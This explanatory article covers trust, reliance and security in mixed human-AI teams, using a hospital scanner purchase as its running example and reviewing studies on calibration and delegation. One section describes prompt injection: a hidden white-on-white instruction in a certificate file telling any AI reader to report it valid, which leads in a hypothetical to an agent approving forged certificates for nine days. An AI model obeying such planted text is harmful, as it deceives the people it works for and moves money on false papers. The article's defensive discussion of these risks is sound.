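# Trust, identification and security in mixed human and AI teams

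## Mixed human and AI teams, and what trust means in them

A human-AI team is a group in which at least one person and at least one AI system work towards a shared goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other's work. Psychologists, computer scientists and automation researchers have long studied such teams, usually with one person and one system, under several names (including human-agent, human-autonomy and human-machine teams). In 2026, AI agents that work in such teams became an ordinary office product. These agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, and they now work in company chat channels, where they take requests from anyone in the channel.

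Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition above in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust*, after three research workshops on the subject. Others are stricter. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No “AI” in Teams*, require at least three members, two of them human, because the relations within a group change in kind once a third party joins. The looser definition includes very different teams. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, who talks to whom and how far each member's result depends on the others, and found five quite different kinds of team. In one study they cite, a person and a face-recognition system decide whom to let into a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and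 Habli doubt that findings carry over freely from one kind of team to another, which is a reason for caution with almost every experiment in the field.

The following example involves a larger team than most of those experiments did. A hospital needs new scanners in place by a fixed date. Its buyer has an agent that tracks the order, books the installation crew and can spend within a budget. The supplier's manager has an agent that schedules deliveries and answers questions about stock. A contractor runs a third agent, which checks safety certificates, customs papers and invoices. They all share a channel. They are a team on either definition, since nobody can install a scanner before it arrives or switch it on without a certificate. Everyone wants the installation to happen on time, but their other interests differ. The supplier would like to be paid early, the hospital would like a discount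 for any delay, and the contractor earns its fee either way.

### Agents that serve a whole channel

Until recently, most people used AI systems alone in private chats, and agents that acted for them used their accounts. Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, works differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it puts the company's model Claude into Slack, a workplace chat application. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so a colleague can pick up a task where someone else left it. Claude remembers relevant information from the channel, schedules work for itself and, if that setting is on, posts without being asked when a thread has gone quiet. Administrators can read a log of what it did and who requested each task. By Anthropic's own count, an internal version creates 65% of its product team's code.

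Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes whose permissions apply when several people steer one agent. Claude has its own accounts, and administrators decide what those accounts can reach in each channel. A member who has no access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, as long as the channel has that access. The line between a team's agent and a person's agent is somewhat blurred, because direct messages run on the individual user's account and, according to Anthropic's product documentation, members can also let Claude use their personal connections to other services for their own requests.

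Slack Code, which Slack (2026) announced in August, brings agents from several makers into the same space. A person tags a coding agent in a conversation, and the agent opens a channel for the job. TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* describes separate tabs in that channel for the conversation, the plan, the code changes and a live preview. People can approve the work before it ships, and when the task ends the channel archives itself as an audit log. Salesforce (2026), Slack's owner, lists agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub, OpenAI and Vercel, so one project may include agents from competing makers.

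OpenAI's dots, which appeared on 29 September 2026, look similar but mostly serve one person each. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents them as "an extension of you", and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, calls them personal assistants. According to the Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 applications and takes messages through Slack or Teams. OpenAI's closer counterpart to Claude Tag came out in April. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then uses together.

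The hospital buyer's agent could be personal or shared. A personal agent has one principal, the person or organisation it acts for, whose wishes determine what it should do. If the whole purchasing department shares the agent, the head of radiology and the finance office may ask it for incompatible things.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most work on trust in teams goes back to a 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ..." (quoted in Carter-Browne and colleagues). The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, whether or not the truster can watch or control them. Lee and See, writing about automation in 2004, describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that another will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could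 be harmed.

The two definitions differ slightly, since one calls trust a willingness and the other an expectation, but both require something to be at stake. Tielman and colleagues add that trust is unnecessary when one party knows exactly how the other will behave. The buyer does not need to trust the supplier's agent about today's date, but does need to trust it about the delivery, because a false answer could cause weeks of delay and the buyer cannot see the warehouse.

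Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the other party that would justify trusting them. Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, such as the contractor's agent being able to recognise an expired certificate. Benevolence is good will towards the one who trusts. It would lead the agent, or the contractor who configured it, to report a fault that the supplier would rather keep quiet. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster accepts, such as giving both sides the same finding and never marking a page as checked without opening it.

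An agent cannot have one trust score that holds for everybody because its benevolence, as Tielman and colleagues point out, depends on who is doing the trusting. The supplier's agent may keep news of a shortage from the hospital because it serves the supplier faithfully. The supplier's manager then has good grounds to trust the agent on this point, but the buyer does not.

A single trust score would also hide the difference between competence and ethics. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words for trust and found two groups: performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (sincere, ethical). Wood gives a military example. One targeting system may find and hit enemy vehicles every time without accounting for nearby civilians. Another may strike less dependably because its designers built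 in restraint, and may be the more ethical of the two. Which system is more trustworthy depends on the kind of trust and the mission.

In practice, judging an agent's good will largely means judging the people behind it: whose instructions it follows, what its maker trained it to do, and what the contractor stands to gain. This makes it hard to separate trust in the agent from trust in the company that built it or in the manager who brought it into the team, and Tielman and colleagues list how to do so as an open problem.

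Reliance means depending on a teammate's work. The buyer relies on the supplier's agent when they book the installation crew based on its message. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. A buyer with an hour left may rely on an agent they hardly trust because they have no time to call the warehouse. Another buyer may trust the agent completely but call anyway because hospital rules require it. Tielman and colleagues therefore advise against experiments that define trust as an attitude but measure only behavior.

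Researchers also distinguish distrust, the belief that another party may act against one's interests, from the absence of trust. On the contractor's first day, for example, the buyer may have no view of its agent either way. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the teammate's actual trustworthiness on the task at hand.

Like people, agents need to estimate whom they can rely on. For example, if the buyer's agent needs someone to sign for a delivery, it should ask the porter on duty and not the one on leave. Tielman and colleagues call this artificial trust, a term that leaves open how closely the mechanism resembles human trust. Some researchers reject the idea because they hold that only people can trust, and many people worry that a machine might classify them as untrustworthy.

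Trust in the team as a whole is different from trust in its individual members. Organisational psychologists define it as a belief, shared among the members, that they can rely on each other to do their parts and deal honestly, and recent work treats it as a state that emerges in the group over time. The buyer could trust each of the three agents and still doubt the team, for instance because nobody is responsible for checking that the delivery date still fits the electrician's date. It is unclear whether a person and an agent can share a belief of this kind. According to Tielman and colleagues, no method yet exists for comparing or combining assessments of trust made by people and by agents, so the buyer's opinion of the contractor and a number in an agent's memory cannot simply be averaged.

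### What makes an agent a team player

A trustworthy agent can still be hard to work with. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, published by Gary Klein and four colleagues in 2004, describes what software must do to coordinate with its teammates. Three of its requirements have become standard, partly through Coactive Design, a method Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. Teammates must be able to observe an agent's status and intentions, predict its behaviour well enough to plan around it, and direct it when priorities change.

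The tabs in a Slack Code channel are an attempt at the first of these, letting people see the plan as well as the result. Agents also need to observe what people do, but they are at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes the agent's position this way: "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." If the buyer and the supplier's manager agree on a new date by phone, both of their agents will keep working towards the old one.

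Predictability is harder to provide because, as Klein and colleagues observed, the more an agent adapts to its circumstances, the less easily its teammates can foresee what it will do. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the problem in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*. The "same" agent may follow a different policy from one interaction to the next because its maker has updated the model, somebody has changed its instructions or tools, or its memory has grown. Users may not notice. Human colleagues change too, but shared norms and accountability restrain them. Anthropic advises teams to retest tasks as models change, which implicitly acknowledges that an agent's good record depends partly on its version and may not carry over to the next.

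Deciding who may direct an agent is harder when a team spans two organisations than when everyone works for the same employer. In the hospital's channel, the supplier's manager should be able to ask the buyer's agent a question but not move its deadline. Klein and colleagues assumed a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to support the joint work and keep coordination from breaking down. People from two organisations under contract with each other have made only part of that agreement.

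The other challenges on Klein's 2004 list include negotiating over goals, managing one another's attention and limiting the effort that coordination takes. Anthropic's account of its own teams gives a concrete example. An engineering leader whose group of agents was working through a backlog taught them to save their questions and ask them together, to repeat the context a person would need, and to limit how many items they showed anyone at once.

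Cooperation requires further abilities when the parties' interests diverge. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues name four capacities for cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding is working out what others want, believe and are likely to do, as when the buyer's agent infers that the supplier is worried about late payment. Communication is sharing information that the other side has reason to believe. Commitment is the ability to make promises others can count on, such as a promise to release the deposit on the day of delivery. An agent could be observable, predictable and directable and still have no way to make a believable promise to a stranger. Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that make the other three easier, such as the hospital's purchase contract, with its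 penalty clause and the courts behind it.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe AI systems as teammates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who would rather see AI systems as powerful tools under human control, argues that the term misleads people about what they are using. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that teaming is inherently human, and that animals and machines can assist a team without belonging to it. Carter-Browne and colleagues call that argument circular because it defines teammates as human and then concludes that machines don't qualify. They also respond one by one to the more specific objections these critics raise.

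One objection to calling an AI system a "teammate" is that people readily ascribe human traits to anything that seems to act for itself, and the word encourages them to do so. The system is then bound to disappoint them in ways they did not foresee. Carter-Browne and colleagues accept this danger but reply that a system can work as a partner while making clear that it is a machine and what its limits are. That seems right, but it depends on what makers choose to say, and they have a commercial reason to like the word "teammate". Anthropic's launch text for Claude Tag, for example, compares using it to working with a teammate.

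Groom and Nass also doubt that a machine can take part in trust, because trust requires both sides to understand that they will suffer if it fails. Carter-Browne and colleagues answer that an agent can estimate how competent and dependable others are, even if it has no emotional trust, and that it is vulnerable whenever it needs an input that somebody else may not deliver. The second point is weak, because depending on an input falls well short of having something to lose. An agent that waits for a missing certificate has failed at its task, but the hospital goes without scanners. Shneiderman's 2020 complaint that AI systems lack the flexibility for teamwork has lost more force than the others, now that agents plan and pursue projects over hours or days.

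Wood instead proposes renaming the human role, so that people who work with opaque and partly unpredictable systems think of themselves as handlers, like someone who works with a trained dog. A retriever trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch when told, but the first will run at full speed and the second will take care to keep the person safe. A good handler knows which kind of dog they have. Handlers cannot see into the dog's mind, but they trust it because of its training and their long familiarity with it, and they are responsible for what it does when they let it go. Wood argues this mainly for war, where the handler role leaves no doubt about who is responsible.

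The analogy fits a shared channel less well. A dog has one handler at a time, whereas any member of the channel may be able to give the agent a command, including, in the hospital's case, people who work for another firm. Familiarity is also a less reliable basis for trust in an agent than in a dog, because an overnight update can change how the agent behaves. Wood offers handling as a starting point and expects people eventually to regard such systems as collaborators.

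None of the standard definitions resolves the dispute. Hughes and Habli complain that these definitions require the AI system to be "acting as team members" without explaining how to distinguish that from the behaviour of a good tool. The most defensible use of "teammate" is therefore a narrow one. A teammate has a role and others depend on its work, and one can check both. The word does not imply loyalty or a share in the losses, and responsibility stays with the principals.

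### Three questions about one message

Colleagues who share an office can usually tell who is speaking by seeing a familiar face, but in a channel they see only a name beside a message. Suppose that, a week before the installation date, someone posts under the name of the contractor's agent that the safety certificate is in order and the hospital can release the payment. The buyer's agent then has to decide whether to pay.

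The contractor's agent may have misread the certificate, or the contractor may have set it up to approve papers without properly checking them, because the supplier brings in most of the contractor's business. Both possibilities raise the question of whether this teammate is able and willing to do what the hospital needs. A record of the agent's past checks, including some that went against the supplier, would help answer it.

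The contractor's agent may also be excellent, but the message may have come from somebody who opened an account with the same name and picture. The real agent's track record doesn't show who the sender is, and if anything it does harm, because the impostor benefits from the good reputation. The buyer's agent needs proof of identity, such as a credential that only the real agent holds.

Finally, the agent may be competent, honest and genuine, but the certificate file contains a hidden instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI system reading it to report the document as valid. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker acts through a trusted teammate, using its real name and access. Neither the agent's record nor its credential would reveal this, and after a long run of correct checks,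 everyone may have stopped looking at the certificates themselves. To protect against it, the team has to check with the body that issued the certificate and ensure that no single message, however good its source, is enough to move the money.

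## When people trust an AI teammate too much or too little

A buyer who stops opening the safety certificates because the contractor's agent has never misread one may be trusting it too much. A colleague who still rechecks every certificate by hand after several hundred correct results is trusting it too little, and gets almost nothing from having the agent on the team. Calibrated trust lies between the two, at the level the agent's performance on certificates justifies. That level may be quite different for customs papers.

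Researchers on automation have often treated calibrated trust as a precondition for people and machines working well together. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) is more cautious, because in several experiments calibrated trust was not enough to produce good results. For example, if the buyer and the agent tend to misread the same certificates, it makes little difference whether the buyer trusts the agent or their own reading. Relying on an agent that does a job somewhat worse than a person would can also be sensible, if this frees the person for something more important. And people sometimes distrust an agent that is performing well, because it acts on information they cannot see.

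### Measuring reliance

A questionnaire can show what people think of an agent, but not whether they rely on it in the right cases. To find that out, experimenters usually record a person's own answer, show them the AI's answer and then record their final one. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because when the two match, nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on.

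Suppose the buyer and the contractor's agent both judge whether certificates are valid, and they disagree on 40 of them. The agent is right in 25 of these cases and the buyer in the other 15. After seeing the agent's answer, the buyer sometimes switches to it and sometimes doesn't:

| | Cases | Buyer switches | Buyer keeps own answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
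| Buyer is right | 15 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 29 | 11 | 26 |

The buyer's rate of correct switching is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Their rate of correct self-reliance is 6 out of 15, or 40%. The five good answers they refused are under-reliance, and the nine of their own that they gave up are over-reliance. Together the pair gets 26 right, whereas a buyer who always followed the agent would get 25, so all this deliberation has gained them one certificate. (The buyer does have some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched equally often but at random would end up with about 22.)

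The pair does better than a buyer who always accepts the agent's answer only if the buyer correctly overrules the agent more often than they reject its right answers, here six times against five. This gets harder as the agent improves. If the agent were right in 35 of the 40 cases and the buyer's two percentages stayed the same, the pair would get 28 right by accepting the agent's answers and 2 by overruling its mistakes. That total of 30 is five fewer than the agent would get alone. The buyer would be judging advice as well as before, but would have fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject.

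### Pairs compared with the better of the two

The largest collection of evidence on this question is now mostly out of date. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). On the measures the experimenters chose, giving the whole job to the stronger party would therefore have been better on average. The comparison with people alone still matters where law, ethics or safety requires a person to be involved.

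The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues got both results with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

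Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also weak at noticing the AI's mistakes. That is plausible, but the arithmetic above would produce some of the effect even if everyone were equally good at noticing them. Either way, the finding is troubling for teams in 2026, because agents now outperform people at many more tasks than they did in 2023, and a person who approves each result is more likely to lower average performance. This doesn't mean the hospital should stop checking, since an average over ordinary certificates is a poor guide to what happens with a forged one.

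The combinations' results also varied by type of task, with losses where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and apparent gains where they created something (g = 0.19, though the interval included zero). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work beforehand. Results in healthcare look better but are hard to compare with these. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found benefits, but they usually used short-term measures of a single task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

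### A tournament in which the combination won

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) set up a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them by how they played.

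In one part of each game, the people agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which beats the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the better agent on every question. Contrary to the older pattern, the people and AI together did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was stronger than the people on average.

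One likely reason is that the question writers targeted the different weaknesses of people and AI systems, so combining the two could help a lot. Another is that the players knew their subject and found out during the game how their agents had done. When their two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one only 27% of the time at first, but 75% by the end. An office may not have these conditions, and it can take months there to learn that an invoice was wrong.

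The players more often trusted the agents too little than too much. They failed to take up a correct answer from an agent in 3.9% of the cases where one would have helped, and gave up their own correct answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These rates are much lower than those in the certificate example, partly because they are calculated over a wider set of cases than open disagreements. They also rose steeply in particular situations. When the team's first answer was wrong and one of the two agents agreed with it, the team rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Being good at quizzes didn't prevent errors of trust. One of the strongest teams relied on its agents too little, a weak one relied on them too much, and teams in the middle had the best balance.

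### Reliance on agents that do the work

When an AI agent can write and edit, reliance is a matter of how much of the work people hand over, not just whether they accept an answer, as in a quiz. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human partner or an agent running on GPT-4o. Participants made advertisements for a think tank's report in a shared workspace, where the agent could write messages, edit text and choose or generate images, but could not submit the result. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

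People paired with an agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people paired with another person. Part of this difference may be due to the rules, since two human partners both had to confirm a submission. The experiment also had no group of people working alone. Independent raters judged the mixed teams' text better and their images slightly worse. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well.

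Participants let the agent write 58% of the text, whereas the average share between two people is 50% by definition. They also seem to have adjusted how much they delegated as they worked. In the minutes after somebody praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise for a human partner made no clear difference. More delegation was associated with better text but not with better images. Ju and Aral interpret this as people learning what their partner can do and delegating accordingly, which is roughly what calibration should look like. But praise is only a participant's opinion, and it would have had the same effect if that opinion were wrong.

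*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, 791 professionals worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Expert judges, who did not know who had used AI, scored the results. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

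Many of the participants with AI in this experiment relied on it heavily, keeping more than three quarters of its sentences in what they submitted. Yet participants with AI had less trust in the results, and were 9 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. They were also worse at choosing among their own ideas. Each participant or pair first produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, but those with AI did so only about 37% of the time. Their chosen ideas were still better on average, because the whole set was better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool may have flattered people's ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. Either explanation would be a reason to have someone who did not work with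 the agent make the choice.

In all these experiments, people could correct the AI's contribution before it counted, which is impossible when teammates have to act at the same moment. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024) describes an experiment in which 110 pairs collected ingredients in a Super Mario cooking game for 12 rounds. After six rounds, an AI player replaced one member of some of the pairs. These pairs then collected on average three fewer ingredients than the pairs that stayed together, even though the AI was the better player. The researchers attributed the loss to coordination failures and reduced trust.

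### How trust changes in larger teams

In teams of three or more, people don't judge an AI teammate only by their own dealings with it. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 247 teams of two and one with 106 teams of three. In the teams of two, people saw an AI partner as less trustworthy than a human one, and so trusted it less. They also identified less with the team when their partner was an AI. The teams of three showed none of these differences. Whether or not the team included an AI, its members trusted the team more if they saw their teammates as trustworthy and similar to themselves.

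The second experiment had fewer than half as many teams as the first and may have missed a small difference, so the experiments cannot confirm that a second human colleague makes people more comfortable with an AI one. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* points out that the participants also interacted only briefly and within narrow limits, unlike colleagues who work together for months.

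Erengin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *You, Me, and the AI* that employees base their view of an AI teammate partly on how a human colleague sees and treats it, and more so if they trust that colleague. Duan and colleagues reached a similar view that year after interviewing 36 people who had worked in teams of three with an AI. According to a university summary of both studies, *The evolution of trust research in human-AI teams*, trust spreads through personal influence, so a respected colleague's endorsement of an AI affects how much others trust it.

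Distrust seems to spread more easily than trust, according to a laboratory experiment in which 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions in linked teams of two people and one AI. People formed their view of the AI within their team by working with it, but between teams they depended on what others told them. Bad reports had more effect than good ones, and people tended to believe members of their own team over outsiders.

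One irritated remark in the hospital's channel could therefore do lasting damage to trust in the contractor's agent among people who have never used it. The remark will probably not mention that the agent failed on a scanned page in Dutch, or that it had read four hundred other pages correctly. Favorable reports also leave out such details. If three people in the purchasing department trust an agent because the same colleague recommended it, their trust rests on one person's experience.

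Talk can also improve calibration when people have evidence to base it on. In the quiz tournament, the order in which teams drafted the agents matched the agents' performance fairly well. The match was closer at the in-person event (a rank correlation of 0.76) than at the online one (0.57). The players in the room talked more about what each agent was like, and they had all watched the same agents get the same questions right or wrong. With only eight agents at each event, however, the difference could be chance.

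### Confidence scores and explanations

The most common remedy for poor calibration is to show a confidence score with each answer. This works only if the scores are accurate, so that an agent reporting 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. In a team with several agents, a given score must also mean the same thing for every agent. In one tournament question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Teams rarely decided by the confidence scores, and when they did, they were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between experiments that showed confidence scores and those that didn't.

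Explanations made no significant difference in their analysis either. The tournament may help explain why. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and checked which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that people would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. People tended to choose answers whose explanations used quotations and wording that resembled the question. Only the use of specific evidence from the question ranked high as a predictor of both. Appropriate switching was 12% higher with explanations that used such evidence. Nobody varied the explanations experimentally, so agents may simply have given better explanations when the questions were easier.

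Whether people learn how their decisions turned out may matter more than either remedy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on results, so participants had hardly any way to learn when the AI was reliable.

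When participants got explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better party alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is stronger. A persuasive explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer, and unless they later see how such answers turn out, they accept the wrong ones too. Berger and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, since none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not.

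Other design choices affect trust but not accuracy. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* lists a visible presence and human-like communication among the things that make people more willing to see an agent as a colleague and trust it. These features can make work more pleasant, but they don't help the agent read a certificate, so a maker who improves only them is pushing users towards over-trust.

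Two simple additions would probably help the hospital most. The agent could quote the certificate line its finding depends on, so the buyer can check it in seconds. The team could also keep a list of past findings that turned out wrong, sorted by document type.

### Widening autonomy one task at a time

Teams can also decide in advance how much an agent may do without review, and change this as evidence comes in. In the tournament's other type of question, any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer, but a wrong answer lost points and shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and that they obtained 79% of what perfect foresight would have gained them. In 73% of cases, though, the team trusted the agent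 too much and muted it later than it should have, often after the agent had already lost them points. In another 18%, the team muted the agent too early, by about ten questions out of twenty. Trusting an agent too little in this way was less common but did more harm.

Muting starts with full autonomy and then removes it. Anthropic describes its own teams doing the opposite. People first review everything an agent does, record which kinds of task it handles well, and let it do those alone after repeated successes. In the team with the large backlog, people initially checked every decision and marked the ones that needed a human. They then taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves, and gradually gave them more complex changes to make. Engineers there have since sent agents to fix 500 bugs independently. Anthropic sells these agents and gives no error rates, so its account shows that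 the method can work but not how safe it is.

The principle is sound, because it makes trust specific to a task and gives people the feedback that most experiments left out. The number of successes needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. If an agent's true error rate is p, its chance of completing n tasks without an error is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 30 flawless certificates, the buyer can be reasonably sure only that the agent gets fewer than one in ten wrong, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300. Thirty would be plenty for an agent that drafts reminder emails but far too few for one that releases payments.

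The calculation also assumes that somebody checked the results, that future tasks resemble past ones and that the agent itself has not changed. A new model version breaks the last assumption, so the team should at least partly restart the count. People tend to check less over time because autonomy is meant to save them that work. A team can still gather some evidence by reviewing a random sample of even the tasks it trusts the agent to do. Anthropic also recommends having a second agent verify the first one's work. This is cheaper than human review, but two agents built on the same model may well miss the same things.

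Teams should not count on an agent to ask when it needs help. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks, a tool for asking the user questions and encouragement to use it. It asked one question across all ten tasks. When they instructed it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. Its questions received only an automatic message to carry on, so the lower score doesn't show that real answers would be harmful. Still, the agent was poor at judging when a question was worth asking.

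### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, people often disagree about whether to keep trusting the system. The National Academies committee cites studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people's trust then split into two clusters. Their general inclination to trust did not explain the split well. A team's average rating after such a failure may therefore describe no one on the team. The committee also wants researchers to measure distrust separately from trust. For example, a buyer might still consider an agent competent but begin to suspect that it favours the supplier, and better accuracy would not remove that suspicion.

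Trust can also recover when little has been done to earn it. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports an experiment in which an AI teammate acted unethically during simulated missions. This lowered nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first. Unless the AI's conduct has improved, such a recovery means that people have got used to its behavior, not that trust has been repaired.

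After an ordinary mistake, the useful steps are to find the cause, fix it and check the agent more closely on that kind of task until it has built up a new record. An apology from the agent is no evidence that it will get the next certificate right. Anthropic's backlog team had its agents write a weekly report that included their "lessons & missteps". This is more informative than an apology, but it can only contain the mistakes that the agents noticed, so people need to add the others.

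The harder case is an agent that an attacker manipulated and its owner has since repaired. Suppose the contractor's agent approved forged certificates for nine days because of an instruction hidden in a file, and the contractor now says the problem is solved. None of the experiments above tested how people respond in this situation, or how they should.

The agent's checks from before the attack still show that it can read certificates, but those from the nine days are worthless, and somebody has to redo them all, including the ones that looked fine. A run of correct results since the repair proves less than it would after an ordinary mistake, because the agent probably gave mostly correct results during the attack as well. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it assumes that errors occur at random, and an attacker aims for an error on a certificate where it will be useful to them.

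The buyer also can't learn much by asking the agent, since an agent still under the attacker's control could give the same reassurance as a secure one. Instead, the contractor should be able to explain how the instruction got in, what the agent had access to in the meantime and what has changed, and should show that the same attack now fails. The explanation also helps people decide which other agents to distrust. If the supplier's agent reads files in the same way, it deserves suspicion too, even though nothing has happened to it. If it doesn't, the only reason to suspect it is that it works in the same channel.

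The tournament suggests a way to bring the agent back. A muted agent could no longer answer for the team, but the team still saw its suggestions on the questions they discussed together and could choose whether to use them. The hospital could similarly let the repaired agent comment on certificates while a person approves them, then compare the agent's comments with the person's decisions. It should also decide at the start on what conditions the agent would regain the right to approve certificates, one type at a time. In the quiz, a muted agent stayed muted until the game ended, so teams that muted one too early lost its help for about half the questions.

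## How an AI system models the people and agents it works with

An agent needs an accurate idea of the people who rely on it, just as they need an accurate idea of what it can do. If the buyer's agent has no record that the electrician works only on weekdays, it may book a Saturday visit. A teammate model is whatever an agent uses to represent a collaborator, such as a table of probabilities, a set of values inside a neural network or a page of notes. Much of the research borrows the psychological term "theory of mind", which means the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

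### What a teammate model contains

The buyer's agent needs to know at least six kinds of things about the others in the hospital's channel:

| Kind of information | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The supplier wants to be paid early | The agent offers a bigger order to get a faster delivery, when early payment would have cost less |
| Knowledge | The installation crew hasn't heard that delivery has moved to Thursday | The crew turns up on Tuesday |
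| Ability | The contractor's agent often misreads handwritten certificates | The agent sends it one and accepts the answer |
| Habits | The head of radiology reads messages only after four | The agent asks at nine for a decision it needs by noon |
| Authority | The supplier's manager can change a delivery slot but not the hospital's deadline | The agent moves the deadline because the manager asked |
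| Beliefs about the agent itself | The contractor's agent expects the buyer's agent to flag doubtful invoices | Each leaves an unflagged invoice to the other |

An agent has to store what a teammate knows separately from what it knows itself. If the agent has read the new delivery date but the crew hasn't, a model that contains only the true date can't show that somebody still has to tell the crew. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a useful model records whose belief an entry describes, what supports it, how certain it is and whether it is still current. A buyer who asks for the cheapest courier may always want that, or may have had a tight budget that month. An agent that can't tell the difference will keep choosing slow deliveries after the budget recovers.

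People are harder to interpret than most programs. Gal and Grosz (2022) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems* that people follow several plans at once, repeat steps and make mistakes, so an action that looks like a change of goal may just be a slip.

### Inferring a type from behaviour

The type-based method is a well-studied way to model an unfamiliar teammate. It goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on games where players have private information. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses how it works for AI agents. The agent starts with a list of types. Each type is a complete rule of behaviour that assigns a probability to every possible next action, given what has happened so far.

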